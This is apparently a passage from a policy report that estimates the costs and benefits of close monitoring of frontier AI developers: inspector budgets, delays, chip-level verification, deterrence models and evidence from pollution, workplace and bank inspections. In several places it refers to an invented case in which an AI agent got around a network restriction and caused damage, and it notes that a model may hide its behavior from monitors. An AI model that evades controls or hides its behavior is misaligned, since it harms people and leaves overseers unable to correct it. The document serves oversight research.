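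Wages are a problem because evaluators could earn far more elsewhere. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, writing for the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, say that nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million, but they give no source for either range. METR's job postings offer up to $503,000, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, which suggests that evaluation organizations have to pay at least the bottom of the engineers' range.

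METR's funding gives some idea of how fast this kind of work is growing. In October 2024, RAND (2024) announced about $38 million for a project shared with METR. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR asked for around $5 million for each of three lines of work in 2026. By August 2026, it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. These numbers don't give a growth rate, since the first covers two organizations and the second is only a request, but METR clearly has much more money than it did.

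METR has not been able to hire as quickly as it has raised money. It had around 35 employees when its founder, Beth Barnes, said it was short of talent rather than funds, according to a Business Insider report relayed by Business Standard. In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers access close to that of its own employees, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. If METR placed six people at each of the five leading developers, it would need 30 people, nearly its whole staff at the time Barnes spoke.

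### A budget for a thousand sites

Suppose a government or treaty body stations four inspectors at each of 1,000 data centers and pays each of them $500,000 a year:

1,000 × 4 × $500,000 = $2 billion a year

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion in capital spending for 2026, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). The inspectors' pay would equal about 0.3% of that. The next table changes one assumption at a time. Its site counts come from estimates, cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, of the number of data centers above 10 MW and above 0.1 MW.

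| Change to the budget | Inspectors | Yearly pay | Share of $725 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,000 | $2 billion | 0.28% |
| 335 sites (low estimate above 10 MW) | 1,340 | $670 million | 0.09% |
| 1,325 sites (high estimate above 10 MW) | 5,300 | $2.65 billion | 0.37% |
| 10,000 sites (low estimate above 0.1 MW) | 40,000 | $20 billion | 2.8% |
| 30 inspectors per site, as at Votkinsk | 30,000 | $15 billion | 2.1% |
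| Pay of $130,000 | 4,000 | $520 million | 0.07% |
| Pay of $3 million | 4,000 | $12 billion | 1.7% |

The budget depends most on how small a site the inspectors have to cover. As better algorithms let smaller clusters train dangerous models, the inspectorate's cost would rise from the figure in the third row of the table toward the one in the fourth, which is more than seven times as large.

Four inspectors are too few to keep one person on site around the clock. A week has 168 hours, so continuous coverage takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. A team of four would have to rely on sensors and cameras at night.

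Periodic visits would cost far less than stationing inspectors at each site. The International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, or a little over two per facility. At that rate, with four people spending a week on each visit, inspecting 1,000 data centers would require about 200 inspectors and $100 million a year. But each site would have no inspectors present for about 50 weeks a year.

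The sum covers little besides salaries. An inspectorate also needs sensors, secure computers, travel, training, managers, lawyers and analysts, and the operators have to pay staff to escort the inspectors and answer their questions. The comparison with capital spending is also loose, because many of the 1,000 sites would belong to companies other than those four, some of them in China. The sum also assumes that 4,000 qualified people exist, which is more than 100 times METR's staff. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, as saying that very few people can answer the technical and governance questions involved. For the next few years, the shortage of qualified people is likely to limit an inspectorate more than the $2 billion cost.

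### The cost of a hold

Monitoring becomes much more expensive if the operator has to wait for it. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a June paper for the Carnegie Endowment, models the finances of a 100 MW data center over a twelve-year life. In the United States, opening a year late would cost such a site about $550 million, or 5.5% of its roughly $10 billion total value. Doubling the price of electricity would cost it less, at $441 million.

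A three-month delay costs about $178 million, or nearly $2 million a day. Four inspectors at $500,000 each cost $2 million a year. If inspections delayed the opening by one day, the program's total cost for that year would therefore about double, and a three-month delay would cost as much as 89 years of the inspectors' pay.

Most of the loss comes from delayed revenue. At full capacity the site earns nearly $200 million a month, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. During the delay, money already tied up in construction earns nothing, and a developer waiting for the site falls behind its competitors. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their conclusions tentative. Their model relies largely on public data, while much of the relevant information is proprietary.

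The model also describes a data center that opens late, and a regulator's hold could cost more or less than that delay. Operators usually receive the chips, their most expensive equipment, near the end of construction, so a late site may have few of them idle. At a working site, the chips are already there and losing value. If an order idled a whole 100 MW site for 19 days, as long as Anthropic's customers went without Fable 5 in June, the operator would lose about $125 million in revenue. But a hold on one AI model seldom idles a whole site, because the developer can usually use the chips for other work.

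The cost of monitoring depends heavily on whether developers can keep working during inspections. If inspectors read logs during a training run, the developer pays for some staff time. If each run needs advance approval that takes two weeks, a 100 MW site with three runs a year could lose 42 days. At $2 million a day, that is $84 million, though a developer that knew the dates would schedule other work and lose much less. A legal limit on review time would probably save more money than cutting the number of reviewers.

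Industry's main objection is that delay sends investment abroad, and the Carnegie model gives this some support. The United States ranks second of the model's ten countries as a place to build data centers, but an extra year's delay drops it to fifth, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. A data center that moves abroad to avoid delay may also be beyond the overseer's reach. However, a year's delay is far longer than the June suspension, which lasted less than three weeks.

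### Slower chips

Checks on the chips can use some of their capacity. Confidential Computing, for example, encrypts data as it moves between parts of the machine, which takes time. Measurements of the slowdown differ widely. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) ran two language models on a single H100 and found that the feature cut the chip's output by 17.7% for one and 21.1% for the other. Users also waited 21% to 30% longer for answers.

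In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested the newer B200 on one machine, with confidential computing on and off. Output fell by 1% to 3% when they configured the software well, but by 30% to 40% with standard software. Both work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business, so an independent repeat would be useful. At the 100 MW site in Carnegie's model, a 2% loss would cost the operator about $4 million a month if it could sell all its capacity, and a 20% loss about $40 million. On these figures, configuring the software correctly saves more than the whole inspection team costs.

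The main expense in monitoring training is rerunning a sample of the work. In tests reported in *OVIG* (2026), this added 14.3% to the computation and caught every attack the researchers tried. Exact replay, an older method, needed 4.75 times as much extra computation, or about 68%. The 14.3% excludes a one-time calibration before training starts. On the 96-day run calculated earlier, a 14.3% increase would mean about 14 more days on the same chips, or that much extra work on other chips during the run. The percentage might be much smaller for a very large run, which needs hardly any more samples than a smaller one.

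Cryptographic proofs of what a developer ran are further from use. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) breaks down their costs for inference, a light form of fine-tuning and small-scale training, all much smaller workloads than a frontier training run. It lists seven open problems that researchers would have to solve to make such proofs practical.

The circuitry that lets a chip count its own operations might take up very little space. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a design with 10,000 security blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each. The total is under 400 million transistors, or less than 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. These figures come from a design, and nobody has built a working prototype. The rival FlexHEG design uses a separate device, and Ansari found no published work on how much it would slow the chip down. Development would take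 18 months to four years, and getting enough of the chips into use would take another four years.

### Secrets, private data and power

Close monitoring requires access to material that thieves would also want, and nobody has a good estimate of how much harm a leak would do. The harm would depend on who got the material. For example, a state that stole a frontier model's parameters would avoid the cost of training one.

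Each evaluator is another place from which secrets can leak. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In the other, attackers systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But a nonprofit of a few dozen people would find it hard to defend itself against a determined intelligence agency, and a treaty body with thousands of inspectors would have to vet them all.

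The usual way to protect confidential material is to keep it at the developer. METR's researchers at Anthropic work in its offices on company laptops. Anthropic can't block their publications, but it can ask them to remove customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture details. UA.News reports that METR may say publicly what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with the removal. *Frontier AI Auditing* also suggests the "clean rooms" that companies use in mergers, where outsiders study confidential files in an isolated environment. It warns that an auditor who works for several developers could carry knowledge from one to another. Secure hardware could reduce the need for trust, but the trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute used only small systems that were not in production.

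Civil-liberties objections are mostly about users. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and legal troubles, and an overseer who can read a developer's inference records can read those conversations too. Even a scheme that shows the verifier very little can expose those conversations. With Cankaya and colleagues' gateway device, for instance, the police or a hostile government might demand the operator's archive of full messages for some other purpose.

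Collecting less information answers part of this objection. Baker and colleagues note that limiting their scheme to large-scale computing also reduces the scope for government overreach. They admit that a frontier model might be dangerous at a smaller scale, so the limit sacrifices some safety. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that FlexHEG devices report only the conclusion of their checks. It describes as an open problem how to stop an operator from passing off the results of undeclared computing as training data.

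Monitoring intrudes much less on privacy when AI is deployed internally. The logs of an agent that writes code inside the company cover the company's own work and mainly expose its employees. An overseer worried about the agent in the invented case would not need to read any customer conversations. A law could therefore let inspectors read internal agents' logs but require a judge's permission to read customers' messages, and set a date by which copies must be destroyed.

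Whoever runs the monitoring also gains power over the companies. An agency with live access knows which developer is ahead and which is in trouble, and its officials could leak that information, or hurry one company's review and slow another's. The Commerce Department can already reimpose its June restrictions without published criteria. If it could also see every training run, it would have many more occasions to do so. Publishing standards, allowing appeals, and separating the people who inspect from the people who can order a stop would help, though each could also slow an emergency response.

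### Smaller firms

A fixed audit fee takes a larger share of a small company's revenue than of a large one's. Massachusetts legislators are considering a bill that, according to Irwin, would require a compliance audit every year and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risk about every four months. If the annual audit cost $1 million and each evaluation cost as much as a level 1 audit, a developer with one model would pay $1.9 million to $2.8 million a year. That is about 0.5% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 10% to 14% for one with $20 million.

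Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, reached a similar conclusion without dollar figures. They studied seven US systems for enforcing security standards, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and compared four approaches for AI. Government-enforced standards would give the most security and impose the heaviest burden. Industry-run certification would be less burdensome, and self-regulation would impose no burden but would leave security uneven. They recommend matching the requirements to each company's risk and capacity, which in practice means sparing most small firms, except those with very capable models.

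The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act estimated that a company selling a high-risk AI system worth about €170,000 would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on compliance and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification, together roughly 5% to 9% of the price. That estimate covered products such as hiring software and was made before legislators added duties for general-purpose models, so it does not measure what those duties cost a frontier developer.

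### Who pays

Donors currently pay for much of the independent evaluation. METR is funded by donations, including money from the UK's AI Security Institute, and by a small contract with the European AI Office. It accepts free use of AI companies' models but not their money. Donors can stop giving at any time and have no duty to fund the evaluations a regulator needs most.

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that developers pay 0.05% of their AI capital spending into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. They estimate this at $10 million to $50 million for each top company, about what large listed companies pay for a financial audit. Applied to the $725 billion planned for 2026, the same rate would raise about $360 million. That would pay for 360 audits at $1 million each, far more than the available auditors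 could carry out, but it would cover less than a fifth of the cost of the 1,000-site inspectorate.

Public funding would free evaluators from financial dependence on the companies they assess, but it would give the officials who set the budget some influence over them. *Frontier AI Auditing* requires that someone other than the assessed company pay for audits at its level 3. A fee fixed in law, like those that nuclear plants and national banks pay, is harder for companies or officials to use as pressure. Developers would pass some of the fee on to customers under any of these arrangements, but customers would hardly notice a fee of a few tenths of one percent of capital spending.

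### What light oversight costs

Monitoring from outside is cheaper than keeping inspectors on site. Epoch AI's *Support us* reports a $2.74 million grant in March 2026 for a public tracker of data centers. The same sum would pay four resident inspectors at one site for about 16 months.

Reserve powers cost more than that, because the staff have to be in place before an emergency. Keeping five investigators on duty at every hour takes at least 21 people, or $10.5 million a year at $500,000 each. In a quiet year they would have no incident to investigate, and a legislature looking for savings might cut them. Their knowledge of the developers' systems would also go out of date unless they spent the time on rehearsals and inspections, which would involve some close monitoring anyway.

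A government that can't see how people use a technology may also restrict more of it than it needs to. Baker and colleagues point out that US export controls on advanced chips apply to more than a dozen whole countries, so they block harmless uses along with military ones. If the government could verify how exported chips were being used, it could permit more sales. The June order against Anthropic was similarly broad.

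Harm that continues unnoticed is the hardest of these costs to estimate. A crude estimate multiplies the daily harm by the extra days before discovery. In the invented case, the overseer who waited for a report stopped the agent 16 days later than the close monitor did. If the agent did $100,000 of damage a day, the delay would cost $1.6 million, a little less than a year's pay for four inspectors. At $10 million a day, it would cost $160 million. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and the harm from a single incident could be zero or exceed every other number in this section.

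The developer may pay very little of the cost of an incident. Hugging Face had to investigate the July break-in and revoke credentials on its own systems, although the agents were OpenAI's. Unless a court or a contract makes the developer pay, it can save money on monitoring while another company pays for the cleanup.

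## When closer monitoring is worth its cost

Close monitoring can reduce harm by making deliberate rule-breaking likely to fail and by stopping dangerous events sooner, whether or not they were intended. Economists have simple formulas for both effects. Nobody has reliable numbers to put into them for frontier AI, but the formulas still show which conditions matter most and how large a danger must be to justify close monitoring.

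### How much detection deters a breach

Suppose a developer could release a model two months early by skipping a required safety test. Let b be its gain if nobody finds out, F its loss if the overseer catches and penalizes it, and p the chance of that. If the penalty also wipes out the gain, the developer's average return from the breach is:

(1 − p) × b − p × F

The breach doesn't pay when this is zero or less, which means:

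p ≥ b ÷ (b + F)

If a developer would gain $100 million from an undetected violation and lose $900 million if caught, a 10% chance of detection is enough to deter it. If the loss is only $15 million, the chance has to be 87%. Under the EU AI Act's ceiling on fines, a company with $30 billion in turnover could be fined $900 million, while one with less than €500 million in turnover could be fined no more than €15 million.

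The two percentages require very different inspection schedules. Suppose the breach lasts six weeks and each visit has an independent 30% chance of uncovering it. To reach 10%, the overseer needs only a one-in-three chance of visiting once during that time. To reach the 87% required when penalties are weak, it has to visit every week, because six visits together have an 88% chance of uncovering the breach (1 − 0.7^6).

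This reasoning comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, assumed that people commit an offense when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money. In his version, offenders are punished but keep what they gained. A survey on the legal website FindLaw gives the variant used above, in which convicted offenders also lose the gain. If the developer keeps the gain, it expects no profit from a breach only when p is at least b ÷ F.

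| Loss from the penalty (gain of $100 million) | Minimum chance if the developer forfeits the gain | Minimum chance if it keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|
| $900 million | 10% | 11% |
| $300 million | 25% | 33% |
| $100 million | 50% | 100% |
| $15 million | 87% | None is high enough |
| $3 million | 97% | None is high enough |

A developer that can keep what it gains by breaking a rule will accept any fine smaller than that gain, however closely the overseer watches. New York's maximum fine of $3 million for repeat violations would then deter almost no violation that a frontier developer would find worth committing. The power to withdraw a model matters because it takes away the gain, though an early release may bring customers and engineering lessons that a later withdrawal can't undo.

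The gain could also be far more than $100 million. If skipping the test let a developer reach the market first and earn an extra $10 billion, a loss of $900 million would deter it only if the chance of detection were at least 92%.

**High fines instead of inspectors.** Becker pointed out that police and courts use resources, while a fine mainly moves money from the offender to everyone else. If offenders care only about average returns, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and fine those enormous amounts. In the example, the overseer could reduce the chance of detection from 10% to 1% if it raised the penalty from $900 million to $9.9 billion.

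However, a company can't pay more than it owns, and Becker noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when penalties are very harsh. A government could be just as reluctant to ruin a developer whose models its own agencies use. The problem is worse if the penalty has to reflect the harm instead of the gain. Friedman (1981) quotes Richard Posner's rule that the best penalty is the social cost of the act divided by the chance of imposing the penalty. For $10 billion of harm and a 10% chance, the penalty would be $100 billion.

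Attitudes to risk also affect the choice. Becker showed that people who enjoy risk respond more to a rise in the chance of conviction than to an equal percentage rise in the penalty, and the US data he cited on major felonies fitted that pattern. Executives who have staked a company on reaching a new capability first may also enjoy risk, which would favor inspections over larger fines. However, FindLaw notes that in the variant where offenders lose their gain, a stronger response to the chance of conviction does not prove that they enjoy risk.

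In Becker's model, p is the chance of conviction, so it depends on more than finding breaches. If an agency notices half of all breaches, can prove half of those, and obtains a penalty in half of the proven cases, p is 12.5%. That agency might do better to hire lawyers than more inspectors.

### When to check a report

An overseer that can't check everything has to decide which reports to verify. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied this problem for people whose income others can learn only by paying to verify it. He offered his analysis as an explanation for ordinary debt. A borrower who owes $100 can keep the accounts private by paying in full, but has to show them to the lender if he offers only $60 and says he can't pay more. The lender therefore pays for verification only in bad years.

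This lending arrangement resembles oversight that relies on reports and holds inspection powers in reserve, but the tempting lie is different. A borrower is tempted to claim that things went badly, and can't fake a payment of $100. A developer is tempted to claim that things went well, which it can easily do even when they didn't. An agency that investigates only alarming reports will therefore never inspect the developer that lies, so it also needs to check some reassuring reports, preferably at random.

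The theory of inspection games addresses how often to check when an inspector and a possible violator each try to anticipate the other. Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation analyzed one of the first such games in 1962, for an arms treaty that allowed only a limited number of visits. A violator who sees inspectors use their last visit can safely break the rules from then on, so inspectors have to hold some visits back.

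In a simple version without that limit, suppose an inspection costs $1 million, always uncovers a breach, and prevents $50 million of harm when it does. Inspecting is then worth the cost only if the developer is in breach more than 2% of the time ($1 million ÷ $50 million). If breaches are rarer, the inspector doesn't inspect, which gives the developer a reason to breach. In equilibrium, the developer breaches 2% of the time and the inspector visits with probability b ÷ (b + F), where b is the developer's gain from an undetected breach and F is the fine. A larger fine therefore reduces the number of visits but leaves the breach rate at 2%.

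The inspector can escape this result by committing to an inspection rate in advance. If 10% is the deterrent level, a public and believable promise to inspect 11% of the time means a developer should expect to lose from any breach. The promise is hard to keep through quiet years. A minimum inspection rate set in law and funded by a fee would make it easier to believe.

### What an earlier stop is worth

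The agent in the invented case did not weigh a fine before it got around the network restriction on 15 June. For events like that, the benefit of monitoring comes from limiting the damage. Close monitoring is worth adding to lighter oversight when:

added cost per year < λ × H × q × (s₁ − s₂)

Here λ (lambda) is the number of dangerous events expected per year, and H is the harm from each if nobody intervenes. Coverage, q, is the share of the risky activity that the overseer can see. The overseer prevents a share s₁ of the harm under close oversight and s₂ under light oversight.

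Suppose one dangerous event occurs every ten years (λ = 0.1), and each would cause $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is then $1 billion a year. With full coverage and a difference of 0.3 between the two forms of oversight, close monitoring prevents an extra $300 million of harm a year. The next table compares that with an added cost of $100 million, which would pay for 200 inspectors at $500,000 each or cover about 50 days of delay at one large data center.

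| Coverage (q) | Difference (s₁ − s₂) | Yearly benefit | Benefit minus cost | Event frequency at which monitoring breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | $300 million | +$200 million | One in 30 years |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | $90 million | −$10 million | One in 9 years |
| 1 | 0.05 | $50 million | −$50 million | One in 5 years |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | $15 million | −$85 million | One in 18 months |

In the second row, the inspectors are as good as in the first, but they can't see 70% of the danger, for instance in undeclared data centers or copies of open-weight models. In the third row, they see everything, but an agency with reserve powers could have acted almost as soon. An overseer that can't estimate λ can use the last column to ask instead whether a $10 billion event is likely to happen more often than once in 30 years.

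**Fast, slow and very slow harm.** The difference between s₁ and s₂ depends on how quickly the damage happens. In the invented case, the close monitor stops the agent after two days, and the agency that waits for a report under California's deadline stops it after eighteen. If the damage accumulates evenly over D days, an overseer that takes T days to stop the agent prevents a share of 1 − T ÷ D, or nothing if T is longer than D.

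| Time over which the damage occurs | Share prevented after 2 days | Share prevented after 18 days | Yearly benefit of close monitoring (λ × H = $1 billion, q = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0% | 0% | $0 |
| 10 days | 80% | 0% | $800 million |
| 50 days | 96% | 64% | $320 million |
| 1 year | 99.5% | 95% | $44 million |

Close monitoring is most valuable when the damage takes longer than a close monitor needs to respond, but not much longer than a distant agency needs. If an AI agent can do all its damage in an afternoon, a monitor that takes two days to respond is useless, and the money is better spent on automatic controls that stop the agent within minutes. If the damage takes a year, an incident report will usually reach the distant agency in time for it to act.

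The 50-day event also shows how a reserve agency can narrow the gap, but only if the engineer notices the problem. Suppose the engineer notices after two days, the agency learns of it a day later under a 24-hour reporting rule, and the agency needs another day and a half to decide and act. It then prevents 91% of the harm, compared with 96% for the close monitor, so the difference falls to 5 percentage points.

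These calculations assume that a government adds close monitoring to lighter oversight. Replacing lighter oversight with close monitoring could increase harm. Suppose reporting duties cover 90% of the risky activity and prevent 60% of the harm from it, while resident inspectors cover 30% of the activity and prevent 90% of the harm from that share. Reports alone would prevent 54% of all harm, and inspectors alone would prevent 27%. Switching from reports to inspectors would cost society an extra $270 million a year, not including the inspectors' pay. Adding inspectors where reports already apply would instead prevent another $90 million in harm a year.

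Deterrence can increase the benefit of close oversight by making events rarer. With full coverage, s₁ at 0.9 and s₂ at 0.6, light oversight leaves $400 million of expected harm a year and close oversight leaves $100 million. If half of the events begin with a deliberate breach, and close oversight deters all of these while light oversight deters none, the expected harm under close oversight falls to $50 million a year and its benefit rises from $300 million to $350 million.

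### Where the formulas break down

The deterrence formula applies only to deliberate choices, and the companies do not appear to have chosen the best-known incidents of 2026. A penalty can still influence how careful a company is, because the company deliberately decides how much monitoring to install and how quickly to investigate an odd log entry. But the company has to expect a penalty for carelessness, and a rule that punishes only intentional breaches gives it no reason to look harder for problems. Harsh penalties can even discourage a company from searching its old logs.

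λ and H are barely known. Suppose five years pass without a single $10 billion event. If such events strike independently and at a constant rate, that record is still compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a rate as high as 0.6 a year. At that rate, the first row's benefit would be $1.8 billion a year, while at one event in a thousand years it would be $3 million. Both results are consistent with the same quiet five years. The constant rate is itself doubtful, because models are becoming more capable and companies are giving them more permissions.

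H presents a deeper problem because it is an average. Average harm is a sensible guide for traffic accidents, where a few bad cases hardly change it, but for some kinds of disaster a few extreme cases can change it greatly. Suppose that when a dangerous event happens, the chance that it does more than x billion dollars of harm is 1 ÷ x, for any x above 1. The chance of more than $10 billion of harm is then 10%, and the chance of more than $100 billion is 1%. An analyst who counts every larger disaster as $100 billion gets an average of $5.6 billion. Raising that limit to $10 trillion gives $10.2 billion, and with no limit the average is infinite. The result depends on the limit the analyst chooses, and past data cannot settle what it should be.

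Even where an average loss exists, it may be the wrong basis for a decision. A one-in-ten chance each year of losing $10 billion and a one-in-ten-thousand chance each year of losing $10 trillion both average $1 billion a year. A large economy can absorb the smaller loss and learn from it. It might not recover from the larger one, and dollars are a poor measure of harm that is mostly deaths. People who buy fire insurance pay more than their average loss for this reason, and a government may reasonably do the same. But there must be a limit to how much more it pays, because otherwise almost any safety measure would be justified, including some that work against each other.

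The remaining term, s₁ − s₂, is the one research could measure precisely. No controlled test has compared close and lighter monitoring of AI developers, so the best evidence comes from other industries.

### Extra inspections in Gujarat

For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with Gujarat's pollution regulator on a study that overlapped with the 2013 auditor experiment. They doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen half of 960 industrial plants, so the regulator could not choose which plants received the extra visits. Officials who decided on penalties did not know which plants were in the treatment group.

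Compliance rose only slightly. One explanation is that the random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose. When it chose its own visits, the regulator inspected half of the plants less than once a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest could receive ten visits. Duflo and colleagues used this data to build a model of the regulator's choices. In its simulations, a targeted inspection reduced pollution three times as much as a random one, even though the regulator had poor information about the plants. The threefold difference comes from the model, not directly from the experiment, so it depends on how well the model describes the regulator.

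The penalties were also slow and uncertain. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"*, describe a plant that was inspected in September 2008 and ordered to close in January 2009. It installed equipment, failed to satisfy the inspectors, received another closure order in May and got permission to operate in June. Even when a plant's latest reading was more than five times the legal limit, the regulator took no further action in roughly 70% of the rounds that followed, according to a regression in the supplement. Letters reminding plants of their obligations had no significant effect on pollution.

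A regulator of frontier AI could station people at all five leading developers, rather than having to choose among 960 firms. Its inspectors would instead have to choose what to examine inside each company, because there are far more training runs, agents and logs than anyone can review. Gujarat's results suggest that inspectors free to follow up on worrying signs would find more than inspectors on a random schedule. Good reports would also help inspectors decide where to look. But a model that hides its behavior may give no warning sign, and a developer could learn to avoid whatever attracts attention, so some random checks are worth keeping even if most of them find nothing.

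The comparison with Gujarat is a weaker guide to the size of the effect. Gujarat's inspectors could measure smoke against a numerical limit, and the plants already knew how to reduce it. AI developers don't yet know how to fix some of the behavior that inspectors would be looking for.

### Surprise visits to California workplaces

Evidence from workplace safety is more favorable. From 1996 to 2006, California's safety agency randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that the agency had not chosen. In congressional testimony with the same title, Levine (2012) reported that inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and their cost by 26%, and that the decline seemed to last at least five years.

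The study detected no harm to firms from the inspections, but it didn't rule harm out. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms and 5.6% of the others had closed, a difference that chance could easily explain. The study estimated that inspections raised sales by 0.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%.

The US Department of Labor's reviewers rated the study's evidence of cause and effect as moderate and disagreed with Levine's description of the design as a randomized controlled trial. The researchers didn't have the list from which the agency drew its names, so they built the comparison group themselves, and it may have included firms that the agency had selected but never visited. The reviewers still found the two groups well matched before the inspections and were confident that the inspections caused at least part of the improvement.

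AI regulators can learn from the study's choice of data. Earlier researchers had relied on firms' own injury logs, but inspectors often find these incomplete and demand better ones, so recorded injuries can rise just because an inspector came. Levine gives an example from the late 1980s, when regulators fined a few large manufacturing plants millions of dollars for poor records. Reported injury rates at very large plants then more than doubled. The 2012 study avoided this problem by using workers' compensation claims. Similarly, if an AI developer reports more incidents after evaluators arrive, the evaluators may be working well. To measure whether the danger has fallen, an agency would need data that monitoring doesn't affect, such as claims by victims or break-ins that other companies detect.

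The firms in the study averaged about 34 employees, and each operated from a single site. An inspector can see much of such a workplace in a day and may tell the owner something new about safety. Frontier developers have many sites and already employ specialists, so the easiest safety improvements may already have been made. A machine guard also stays in place once installed, whereas a developer may replace a model within months of its evaluation, so it would be unwise to expect one visit to an AI company to help for five years.

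The price of an inspection also matters. Levine very roughly valued the five-year benefit of one workplace inspection at $230,000, so a basic AI audit, which costs $300,000 or more, would have lost money at those firms. In *The Impact of Inspections on Plant-Level Air Emissions*, Hanna and Oliva (2010) put the average cost of a US air-pollution inspection at $2,000 to $5,000 and cautioned that monitoring with no financial consequences may not reduce emissions. Other industries can justify inspections that prevent small, frequent harms because each inspection is cheap, but close monitoring of AI has to prevent rare and very large harms to be worth its cost.

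### Extra supervision of US banks

The closest comparison is bank supervision, the model for Wills's proposal. Its effect is hard to measure because supervisors spend the most time on the banks that worry them. To address this problem, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, used differences between the twelve districts of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The districts still have roughly the borders set under a 1913 law, and the team in each one pays special attention to its own largest banks. At the end of 2014, the largest bank in the New York district had $2.6 trillion in assets, while the largest in the St. Louis district had $26 billion. A $26 billion bank therefore gets a great deal of attention in St. Louis and would get much less in New York.

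The researchers compared banks near the top of their district with similar but lower-ranked banks elsewhere. According to their working paper, first issued in 2016 and revised in 2019, the top banks received more than twice the supervisory hours that their size and other characteristics predicted. Their share of loans in serious arrears was 15% to 25% lower. A 20% increase in hours was associated with a 9% to 10% fall in the volatility of earnings, which was equivalent, in its effect on the risk of failure, to holding 1.5 to 2 percentage points more capital. Growth and profits were no lower.

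The benefit of closer bank supervision was largest in downturns. Byambaa, Hirtle and colleagues (2020) conclude in *How Does Supervision Affect Bank Performance during Downturns?* that supervision needs to be judged over a whole economic cycle. During a boom, careless and careful lenders look much alike, so a review would understate the value of supervision. A review of AI monitoring after two quiet years could make the same mistake. But an agency could also use this argument to excuse a program that does nothing, so it should say in advance what it would expect to find in quiet years, such as faults that developers fixed because an evaluator raised them.

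Other bank studies also link supervision to lower risk. The working paper cites research in which banks took more risk and earned less after a nearby supervisory office closed. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, describes a study that linked public enforcement orders to later reductions in risk. None of these studies identifies which part of supervision works. It could be the examiners' questions, the data systems that banks build to answer them, or the extra influence that a bank's own risk managers gain when a supervisor agrees with them.

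The results call for caution, partly because all three researchers worked at the New York Fed, which supervises banks. They acknowledge that the top banks may differ from the others in ways they could not measure, such as how much competition they face. Most importantly for AI, the sample excludes the very largest US banks because no bank in another district is comparable. These banks are the most like frontier developers in their resources and political influence, and Beim's review suggests that supervisors may defer to them. The results therefore support close supervision of large companies but don't show that it works on the very largest ones.

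With only five frontier developers, a government can't run a study that matches hundreds of firms. It could instead randomly assign some training runs or groups of agents within each company to closer review, then compare how quickly each level of review catches faults that testers have planted. This would measure detection directly but not deterrence, because the whole company would know about the test.

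### The field results in the value formula

In the earlier example with s₂ at 0.6, light oversight leaves $400 million of expected harm a year. If close monitoring reduced that by 9.4%, as inspections reduced injuries in California, it would save $38 million. A 26% reduction, like the fall in injury costs, would save $104 million, and a reduction in the range found for bad bank loans would save $60 million to $100 million. Only the 26% reduction would save more than the $100 million cost, by about $4 million.

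To produce the $300 million benefit, close monitoring would have to remove 75% of the harm that light oversight leaves, about three times the largest of these effects. That might be possible for AI, because an evaluator with live logs could cut the response time from eighteen days to two, whereas a safety inspector doesn't stay beside a machine to stop it. The $300 million benefit would also be possible if light oversight of AI prevents very little harm today. If s₂ were zero, a difference of 0.3 would mean a 30% reduction in harm, close to what inspections achieved for injury costs.

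## How laws and proposals choose which developers to watch closely

The value formula can also help decide which companies to watch. Suppose that four resident inspectors cost $2 million a year and would prevent an extra 30% of the harm from a $10 billion event. They are worth their pay at any company with more than a 1-in-1,500 chance of causing such an event in a given year:

$2 million ÷ (0.3 × $10 billion) ≈ 0.00067

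Nobody can measure that chance for a particular company, so legislators use things that are easier to measure: the compute used to train a model, a company's revenue or research spending, what its models can do, or its record of incidents.

### What each measure gets wrong

A developer can work out the compute for a training run before it starts, so a compute threshold gives both the company and the agency early notice. But compute doesn't indicate what a model is for. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) limits this problem by counting only foundation models, which developers train on broad data for many kinds of task, so a large weather model would not qualify. Compute thresholds also miss small models distilled from larger ones, and they become less effective every year as algorithms improve.

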